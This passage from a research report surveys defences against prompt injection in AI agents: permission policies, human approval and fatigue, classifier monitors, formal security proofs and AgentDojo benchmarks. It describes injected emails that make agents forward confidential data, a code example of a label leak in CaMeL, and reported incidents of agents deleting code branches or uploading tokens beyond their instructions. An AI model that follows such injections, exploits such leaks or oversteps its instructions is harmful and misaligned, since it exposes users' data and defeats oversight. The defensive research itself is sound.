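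The comparison also cannot determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving unrestricted tool results to the model that updates its policies, and they recommend that any model making a security decision see only narrow, structured information. In Shi and colleagues' main tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, and attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. This is encouraging, but the guarantee against growing permissions means little when nobody refuses an expansion. Narisetty and colleagues note that having a language model write the policy makes it harder to meet the requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. The program that checks each call remains simple, but its decisions depend on the quality of the rules it receives.

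A sensible compromise is to have people write the general rules and a model write the rules for each task. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each set fixed rules that apply to every task, in a stated order of priority. A model can then add detailed rules for a particular task, but it cannot override a fixed rule that forbids something. For example, a company could permanently forbid an agent that handles personnel files from sending mail to outside addresses, and the model could not lift that ban even if it misread a request.

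### When users write their own rules

Users differ in what they want an agent to do, so a developer's rules will not suit everyone. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. They found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products.

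In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people outside the software industry benefit from writing permission rules. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

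One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model refers some actions | Person writes rules first |
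|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That approval rate partly reflects who was asked, because participants who had chosen "never" received no request. But this cannot explain the low share of actions blocked, because automatic refusals count as blocked.

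Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, after the initial random assignment. The difference between the rule-writing group and the group with the screening model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also had no attacker, and the simulated agent overstepped on its own. The results are still a reason not to assume that people will make firm decisions in advance when they can decide later.

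Rules about consequences also need a way to determine which tools have those consequences. Yan's prototype uses a language model for this. In a separate test, "never" rules based on the model's classifications failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

### Ten approvals or one endorsement

A person usually decides when no rule settles whether an action is acceptable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that can use read-only tools freely but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

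An approval is a person's consent to one action. A person can instead endorse a piece of data, which tells the software to treat it as trusted. The difference matters most in data-dependent tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list that arrived by email, and each item requires a tool that the agent may use only in a trusted context. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete all ten items without asking again.

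The Microsoft researchers built this choice into an agent called Prudentia. Before Prudentia reads untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. If it needs an email only to answer a question, it can read the email without an endorsement, because losing its trusted context will not block anything it plans to do.

Endorsing an email takes less effort than approving each call, but more depends on that one decision. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, asking the agent to forward a confidential file. A user who approves each call sees a separate request for that item, while one who endorses the email has only one chance to notice it. If they miss it and endorse the email, the software treats the attacker's item as trusted. FIDES's either-or rule for email could then let the file leave the company.

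Endorsement therefore works best for short text from a known author, if the user can see everything the model will read. It is a poor choice for a long web page or an email with hidden text. The researchers did not add a similar shortcut for loosening restrictions on private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They leave those decisions to approval of individual calls.

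Approving ten calls separately is safer than giving one endorsement only if the user reads each request. A user who has stopped reading by the fifth request spends more time and may be no better protected.

### How people respond to approval requests

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, the company reported a figure of 97%.

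These rates do not by themselves show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This difference suggests that people engage more with plans, although a user may reject a plan simply because another approach would be better.

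In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor asked 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent, without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

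The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic published the results while announcing that a model would replace most approval prompts, which gave it a reason to emphasise human error. But about five in six people approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and these factors are unlikely to explain all of those approvals.

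The decline is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, connect earlier research on security warnings with what software practitioners told them about agents. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests:

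| Reported behaviour | Share |
|---|---:|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. People may overstate how carefully they read, so the true proportion of careful readers could be lower than reported. About three-quarters of participants said they looked more closely at an agent's requests to write or delete something or to gain greater privileges.

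General caution does not seem to be enough to prevent careless approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference.

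Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason is unclear from the survey, but the result gives little reason to expect that telling users about the risks will make them read approval prompts. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were more careful about several dangerous kinds of action, perhaps because they were used to checking something concrete.

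Reducing the number of requests is a more promising approach. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. With sandboxing, the software asks the user only when a command tries to go beyond the approved folders and servers. Anthropic did not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's own file tools.

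An approval system can fail when it prompts people so often that they turn it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent was running with automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports are not enough to calculate the added risk, because that would require knowing how many people use automatic approval safely.

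### What approval can catch

Human approval can also prevent harm that no attacker caused. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far while trying to help. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. A defence that looks only for injected text would miss all of these, but a person asked to approve a deletion can refuse it whatever the cause. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions for this reason.

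Some decisions also depend on knowledge that only the user has. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise "urgent" emails, where even a perfect model could not know what the user considers urgent. Careful review can be very effective: in Shi and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed Progent's initial policy and every proposed expansion. However, that person was there to check the rules, unlike a developer who is trying to finish something else.

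Approval can also establish accountability by identifying who agreed to an action. That requires a record, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Even a recorded click is weak evidence that the person understood the consequences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that approval requests that people click through may create only an "illusion of oversight". An organisation could then blame users for decisions that the interface gave them little chance to make well.

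Even an attentive user may lack the information needed to judge a request. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A prompt can also mislead. Yan points out that a malicious tool may have an innocent name and description, and a hijacked agent may offer a plausible reason for a harmful call. A better prompt would state the effect, such as which files the agent will delete or who will receive a message. Ordinary software would determine this from the call itself wherever possible.

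Anthropic's alternative is a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither the agent nor a hostile web page can address it directly. In the experiment where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the model blocked 89%.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the model missed 17%. In these cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, for example by treating a request to tidy up proposed code as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic concedes that the model is arguably worse than careful human review of every action. It does not tire as people do, but an attacker who finds a way past it may be able to reuse that method.

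A system could also predict what each user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a survey of 205 users and a preliminary model that predicts their choices about sharing data. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference, so a system trained on hurried approvals could learn to approve requests that the user would have refused after reading them.

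## What can be proved about these defences, and what cannot

A test shows only that a defence stopped the attacks the testers tried, whereas a proof can cover every attack that fits a stated threat model, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But a proof applies only to agents that meet its assumptions, and it needs an exact definition of "secure". Such a definition is hard to find because a useful agent has to reveal some private information and act on some text from strangers.

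### Non-interference and the calendar assistant

The classical definition is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982. It requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. An agent fails if the attacker can see any difference between two runs that have the same text from the attacker but different secrets.

Dongol uses a calendar assistant to show why this is too strict. Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. If an attacker requests one, the reply depends on what is in Alice's calendar, so the agent fails, even though it did what she wanted. To pass, it would have to stop sending her calendar to strangers.

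One way to relax the definition is declassification, in which someone lists what the agent may release, but each task needs its own list. Another option is to call an agent insecure whenever its model follows an injected instruction, but that is also too strict. Suppose the attacker's email says "send your calendar" instead of requesting a meeting. If the agent complies, the attacker learns only what a meeting request would have revealed.

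Non-interference still suits secrets that should never leave the system, and software can enforce it for more than one kind of agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a provenance label. The paper proves a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent runs. Lean, a proof checker, verified the theorems.

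This version of the property differs from the classical one in two ways. It compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single runs, because language models are random. It also lets a secret affect whether a run finishes, because a policy check may stop one run and not another. The difference between two runs that differ only in their secrets is still limited. It is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each visible outcome. If the runs fail to finish with probabilities *f*₁ and *f*₂, it is at most (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2, so when both fail 10% of the time, it is at most 0.1.

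A program in this language can also endorse untrusted data as trustworthy without a person's approval. For example, it can endorse the category that a quarantined model has assigned to an email. Garby and colleagues prove that such an endorsement cannot make a secret public, whatever untrusted text the attacker supplies. But the endorsed data may still be wrong, and the agent may act on it.

The proof matters because informal flow tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, the system whose planner writes a program before it fetches any data. In outline, the leaking program is:

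```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

When the balance is high, the third line makes `tmp` false and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and CaMeL allows the email. When the balance is low, no email goes out. So the outsider can learn whether the balance is high, even though every label check passed. An injected email could not simply add these lines, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read the email. But the example shows that the checks alone do not guarantee secrecy.

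A second leak comes from the ordinary Python loop that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. The label tracking doesn't cover the loop, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol proposes a definition that permits the calendar reply without a list of permitted releases. The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor. The reference agent's model does its normal work, such as summarising emails, but never obeys an instruction in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it can produce is one the reference agent can also produce.

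To state this exactly, let Sec(*r*) be the secrets in a run *r*, Act(*r*) the text the attacker supplies, and Obs(*r*) what the attacker sees. Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ leak the pair of secrets (*s*₁, *s*₂) if

Sec(*r*₁) = *s*₁, Sec(*r*₂) = *s*₂, Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂).

Non-interference allows no leaks. Relative security allows the real agent to leak a pair if two runs of the reference agent, starting with the same memory and trusted inputs, also leak that pair. The attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one that fooled the real agent.

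In the calendar example, the instruction "send your calendar" lets the attacker distinguish one calendar from another. This leak is acceptable because a genuine meeting request would do the same with the reference agent. If the real agent also has a password reset code and follows an emailed instruction to include it, the agent is not relatively secure, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

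The idea of relative security comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may run instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 used this to steal data. A program is relatively secure in that setting if running instructions early reveals nothing that running them in order would not.

Relative security can accept an agent that reveals more than the reference agent does. Suppose an agent's task is to tell a correspondent whether a guess at a secret number is right, and an injection makes the agent send the number itself. Given the right guess, the reference agent would also let the attacker tell any two possible numbers apart, so the real agent counts as relatively secure. Yet it reveals the whole number at once, while the reference agent answers only one guess. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative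 security, that rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before anyone knows the secret.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that withdraws tools from an agent once it reads untrusted content. Dongol's main theorem concerns agents that meet these conditions:

1. A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, and ordinary software carries it out.
2. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor.
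3. At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and nothing restores those tools later.
4. The attacker cannot see that the monitor has refused a call.
5. Each injection produces a single tool call, and the model's timing in obeying it does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

Any such agent is relatively secure on every run that ends, regardless of its plan or how vulnerable its model is to injections. This result covers an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's outgoing messages, but not their timing.

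The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent. They behave identically until the first untrusted read, because the model has no hostile text to obey before then. After that, they differ only when the real agent attempts an injected call. The monitor refuses the call, the attacker sees nothing, and the plan continues from the same step. Each run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker text and visible messages, so any leak in one is also a leak in the other.

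In Dongol's example of the stolen account number, the monitor would withdraw the web-page tool when the agent opened the email. The agent could still do Alice's task, because summarising an email doesn't require fetching a page. In Project X, however, withdrawing the mail tool would stop the agent from sending the manager the summary.

Narrower tools can reduce this drawback. In one of Dongol's models, a mail server offers a separate sending tool for each recipient. A designer could do the same in Project X and keep only the tool that writes to the manager. The theorem would then cover every injection except one that uses this tool, and a message sent that way would go to the manager, not the attacker.

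An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Restoring them in the same conversation is unsafe, because the model can still read the earlier email and may obey it once the tools return. Dongol proves that the monitor can restore them when a new session starts, if the new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content, in long-term memory as well as the visible conversation. The result also requires that the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever, since the plan would then never advance.

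Isabelle, another program that checks proofs, verified these results. The proofs and case studies together run to about 31,600 lines, and Dongol generated the proofs with help from Anthropic's Claude models. A checked proof is unlikely to contain a logical mistake, but it doesn't show that a deployed agent meets the five conditions.

### Early, middle and late fences

In some agents the plan itself decides when to withdraw a tool. Dongol compares three plans that use a lock, which disables the sending tool for the rest of the run:

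| Plan | Order of steps | What an injection can send out |
|---|---|---|
| Early fence | Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Late fence | Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret as well |

With the middle fence, the agent has no sending tool by the time it reads the secret, but any private data it remembers from an earlier session can leave before the lock takes effect. An injected email introduces its own leaking call, which the model may make as soon as it has read the email. In processors, by contrast, it is enough to place a barrier just before the instruction that would leak.

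The fence theorem avoids this gap because the monitor withdraws the tools as part of the read, before the email's text reaches the model. An agent that withdraws its tools only after its model judges an email suspicious has the same weakness as the middle fence.

### Approval of a tool and approval of an exact call

With the user's approval, an agent can keep using a tool after reading untrusted content. The proofs depend on whether the user approves a tool or one exact call.

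Suppose an agent repeatedly reads an email, gets a reply approved by Alice, and sends it. If her approval applies to the sending tool and not to the specific reply, the monitor allows the next message whatever it contains. Now suppose an attacker's email contains an instruction to send Alice's private data, and the model follows it just after she approves her reply. The monitor lets the data out. The injected call also uses up her approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted to send.

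A limit on the number of messages fails in the same way. If the monitor allows one message per task, an injected instruction can make the agent send the attacker's message before the intended one. The limit works only if the agent sends the intended message before it reads untrusted content.

Requiring Alice to approve the exact reply removes the problem, because an injected call then succeeds only if it sends the message she approved. Dongol proves that such an agent is relatively secure against every injection that uses the sending tool, as long as the model doesn't obey injections forever. The agent eventually sends every approved reply and sends nothing else. Exact approval therefore leaves the agent more useful than a fence that withdraws the sending tool.

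An attacker who can time the messages can still learn a little about the private data. If the data equals the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the reply arrives slightly early, so the attacker can infer that the two match.

The proof treats Alice's approval as a trusted input, so its guarantee does not cover a user who approves a reply without reading it. Exact approval ensures that the agent sends what the user accepted, but not that the user was right to accept it. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned, most testers approved a dangerous command.

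### What the fence theorem leaves out

The largest exclusion is the ordinary agent loop, which has no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent to compare it with. Repairing software, for instance, usually requires this kind of loop. The theorem also leaves out:

- harm that leaks nothing to the attacker, such as deleting the user's email
- injections that alter stored data without calling a tool
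- a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's refusals
- tools whose reply depends on the query
- anything the attacker can infer from the number of messages
- mistakes by the planner

The second exclusion can let an attack get past a fence. Suppose the plan reads a secret, reads the attacker's email and returns the email to its sender. An injection overwrites the stored email with the secret, and the plan's own permitted call then sends the secret to the attacker. Dongol proves that the agent is relatively secure again if a sandbox discards whatever the injected steps write and the fence covers reading as well as sending.

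A monitor that refuses every call also passes, because the attacker never sees anything and there are no leaks to compare. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so both agents are useless and comparing them doesn't show how much usefulness was lost.

Because the standard is relative, removing a tool can make a secure agent count as insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret by fetching a web page. The agent meets the standard because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor withdraws only the tool that the plan uses, the reference agent stops revealing the secret, but the real agent still leaks it through the web page. The real agent then fails the standard, even though the attacker learns no more than before.

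Dongol also gives verdicts on 25 example agents, but many of the favourable verdicts cover only one attack. For example, one agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's address from an approved list, and it withstands the first two injections Dongol tried. A third injection tells it to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, so an attacker who sees whether the permitted request went out learns whether the secret is 0. The fence theorem is stronger evidence than these verdicts because it covers every injection that meets its conditions.

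### Limits on defences that read or rewrite text

Other proofs concern what defences cannot do. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way. They ask how well any method could identify a passage's source from the model's internal representation of it. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

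½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text, the same measure that Fei and colleagues used for forged account numbers. The error is zero only if the two kinds of text never produce the same representation.

A single word's initial representation can't show who wrote it, because it is the same whoever the writer is. For the richer representations deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume that text from different sources overlaps, but don't prove it. They add that finite training cannot certify a model's behaviour on infinitely many ways of encoding a request. That is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from training, but it doesn't show that every model must fail.

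Their security property also allows a model's decisions to depend on what untrusted text means, and forbids them only from depending on how the text is encoded. A model that obeyed an attacker's order to forward the top email in Project X, no matter how the attacker phrased it, would satisfy this property, so even a perfect score would not stop the theft.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They prove that a wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

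- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.
- It is continuous, which means that similar prompts produce similar rewrites.

The proof uses a path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The wrapper leaves every prompt along the safe part unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at the end of that part unchanged. That prompt lies on the boundary, so it doesn't count as safe.

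The result has little bearing on the monitors described earlier in this report, because a monitor doesn't have to be continuous. It can allow mail to one address and refuse mail to another that differs by one letter. Bhatt and colleagues' proof excludes hard blocklists and systems that reject inputs, and Pant and colleagues' proof excludes policy engines outside the model, so neither rules out a dependable system-level defence.

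### When an attack looks legitimate

An argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reaches further, because it doesn't depend on where the defence sits. It uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. On this theory, whether information should flow from one party to another depends on the norms of the setting. Secrecy alone doesn't settle it, since people share private facts with doctors and banks for good reasons. Five parameters describe a flow, shown here for the two emails in Project X:

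| Parameter | The summary | The theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the agent | The user, through the agent |
| Recipient | The user's manager | An outsider |
| Subject | The people working on Project X | Whoever the top email concerns |
| Type of information | A progress report | A confidential message |
| Transmission principle (the condition that permits the flow) | The user asked for it | The attacker asked for it |

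An attacker can make a forbidden flow look proper by supplying a false value for one of these parameters. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, the user wants only a summary of pending finance emails. One email claims that the finance department has cleared the user's assistant to send expense confirmations. If that were true, sending a confirmation might be fine. An agent that believes such claims will obey false ones, but rejecting them means it will sometimes ignore true ones.

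An attacker can also influence the agent's judgement of what the user would want without changing the parameters. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Whether confirming serves the user or the attacker depends on whether the story is true.

The formal version considers two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has created the same appearance. Let *o* be everything the agent can observe, including any evidence it has verified, and let π(*o*) be the probability that it acts. Since *o* is the same in both situations,

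P(carries out the attack) + P(blocks the legitimate action) = π(*o*) + (1 − π(*o*)) = 1.

When a legitimate request and an attack look identical to a defence, lowering the rate of missed attacks raises the rate of wrongly blocked requests by the same amount, and vice versa. The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the practical question is how often the two look identical.

More evidence can make an agent's errors rarer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a delegated task and then a request outside its scope, with no attacker involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no history with the sender, and 7.0% after it had seen legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 32.2% to 24.2%, and GPT-5.4 from 36.2% to 24.5%. All three still carried out more than 90% of requests within scope. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised messages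 to outsiders in 34% of cases, and in none after the user said that external messages needed approval. In these tests, unauthorised actions fell without a matching rise in refusals of legitimate requests, which the theorem permits when new information distinguishes the two.

The most reliable defence against false claims is to verify them. A system can check a sender's identity cryptographically, compare a claim with company records or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that each method checks only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. That is true of an agent that considers every kind of claim, but a designer can decide that certain actions will never depend on an unverified claim, however plausible.

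### Whether the two results conflict

The formal theorem covers every policy, including a fixed rule that ignores context, such as "never send mail outside the company after reading untrusted content". Such a rule never carries out the forbidden action (π(*o*) is zero), so no story in an email can make it do so, and its only errors are legitimate messages that it blocks. Only a policy that sometimes acts on an unverified story can fall for a false one. The warning in the paper's title that agents may always fall for injections therefore applies to policies that judge context, while the loss of usefulness applies to fixed rules as well.

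The rule causes even that loss only when someone needs the agent to write to outsiders. Whether the agent should then act depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a share *q* of identical-looking requests are attacks, acting on a genuine one brings a benefit *b*, and acting on an attack does harm *h*. On average, acting is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*b* > *qh*. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the agent should act only when fewer than about 1 in 100 such requests are attacks. An attacker who learns this can raise *q* by sending more attacks, which favours a fixed rule for the most damaging actions.

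The fence theorem is consistent with this result because it guarantees only security, not usefulness. In one of Dongol's own examples, an agent labels its user's notes as private and refuses to send an outsider anything computed from them. The agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks every honest reply.

The two results also count different things as attacks. Suppose an attacker pretends to be a client and asks Alice for a meeting. Her calendar assistant replies, and the reference agent would have done the same, so Dongol counts no added leak. The reply may still violate contextual integrity, because Alice might not have wanted an impostor to see her calendar. Relative security measures leaks against the user's plan, so it cannot detect when the plan itself allows too much disclosure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ask whether the disclosure was appropriate, which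 requires facts about the world that the agent may not have.

This difference matters because injected content can be false data, without any instruction, that the agent mistakes for trusted data, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The reference agent disobeys injected instructions but still uses the data that its plan tells it to read. A false meeting request therefore misleads both the reference agent and the real agent, and relative security records no difference between them. If the agent mistakes the false data for a trusted input, such as Alice's approval, the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat false data as the central case, and their defence is to verify the facts on which an action depends. For example, a system can take an email's sender from the mail server's record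 instead of asking the model who wrote the message.

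## Benchmark trials of security and usefulness

The fence theorem guarantees security but doesn't show how much of a user's work an agent can still finish. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, in which an agent attempts a set of tasks in a simulated environment while facing attacks. The most widely used benchmark for prompt injection is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and others released in 2024.

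### How a trial runs

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. Each setting has its own attacker goals, such as making the agent transfer money. A security trial pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same setting. The original release had 629 of these pairs, and later versions have more.

1. The software fills a simulated bank account, mailbox or workspace with data and plants the attacker's text where the agent is likely to read it.
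2. The agent receives the user's request and calls simulated tools until it gives a final reply.
3. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers measure utility both with and without an attack. An agent can do what both the user and the attacker want in a single run, as when the Project X agent sends the manager a good summary and also forwards the stolen email.

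The checking programs sometimes misjudge a run. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks marked as successful and found that the software had blocked the attacker's call in some of them. In others, the agent had taken an action that their policies permitted, such as sending a Slack message with no link and no confidential data, or the attack had only changed the wording of a reply. They counted none of these as successes. Excluding blocked calls is clearly right, but the other exclusions depend on what a defence is supposed to prevent, since a user who received a false recommendation might well consider the attack successful.

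The attacker's text is usually fixed before the trial too. Costa and colleagues used an attack that names the agent's own tools and lists the calls the attacker wants. An attack success rate of zero shows that the defence stopped those texts, but an attacker who knows the defence could write different ones. Xiang and colleagues say that attackers' goals in benchmarks are often too easy to tell apart from the user's task. A subtler attacker might change a $100 transfer to $1,000, with the same tool and recipient as in the user's request.

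### Attacks that FIDES and Progent stopped

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, the system that labels data by source, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that runs every tool call its model requests, and with a simple defence called Tool Filter, in which a model removes the tools a task doesn't seem to need. The counts below leave out the runs they considered misjudged.

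| Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| Basic agent | 152 |
| Tool Filter | 20 |
| FIDES with its policies switched off | 21 |
| FIDES with its policies switched on | 0 |

FIDES with its policies off did no better than Tool Filter, because the planner can reveal a hidden email and then follow the instructions in it. The improvement came from the policies, which refuse consequential actions after the planner has revealed such an email. Costa and colleagues describe the 152 as almost all the attacks, but it is only about a quarter of even the original 629 pairs. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how often an attack on GPT-4o works.

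The result also depends on the labels. The researchers based them on AgentDojo's own attacks, so no attack could arrive through a field that FIDES trusted. They also report that the policies didn't check the arguments passed to tools. If the user asked the agent to pay a bill, a false account number in the bill might have gone through, and attacks that request a separate action wouldn't reveal this weakness.

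In work first published in 2025, Shi and colleagues tested Progent's permission rules on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. The rules reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Costa and colleagues found a much lower undefended rate with the same model, so one study's undefended rate shouldn't be compared with another's defended rate.

Shi and colleagues also varied how Progent handled changes to its rules. Rejecting every update that loosened the rules was the safest automatic setting. Accepting all of them was slightly less safe but still gave better security and utility than fixing the rules at the start, probably because other updates tighten the rules as the agent learns more. Only 6% of updates loosened the rules, so a person reviewing them would have had few decisions to make.

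On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, the rate fell to zero.

Progent also helped models that already resisted injections. It reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for the largest version of Meta SecAlign. In both cases, Progent stopped more than nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These results are good evidence for combining model-level and system-level defences.

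### What the policies cost

Shi and colleagues report that Progent left utility on AgentDojo about the same. FIDES had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed in the 2025 tests when there was no attack:

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
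| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both had to obey the policies. This shows that hiding untrusted text from the planner is better than letting it read everything and then blocking its actions. But someone deciding whether to protect an agent at all would compare the first and last columns, where the average falls by 34 points. The loss is nearer 30 points if every task counts equally, because office work has the most tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the 2026 paper that introduced the agent Prudentia, also puts the loss from defences of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

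Part of the loss came from the policies working as designed. In banking, for example, once the planner has read a file of instructions, FIDES no longer lets it schedule a payment. The rest came from GPT-4o handling the hidden variables badly. It confused their names, for example, and in one Slack task it made its context untrusted by fetching a list of channels it didn't need.

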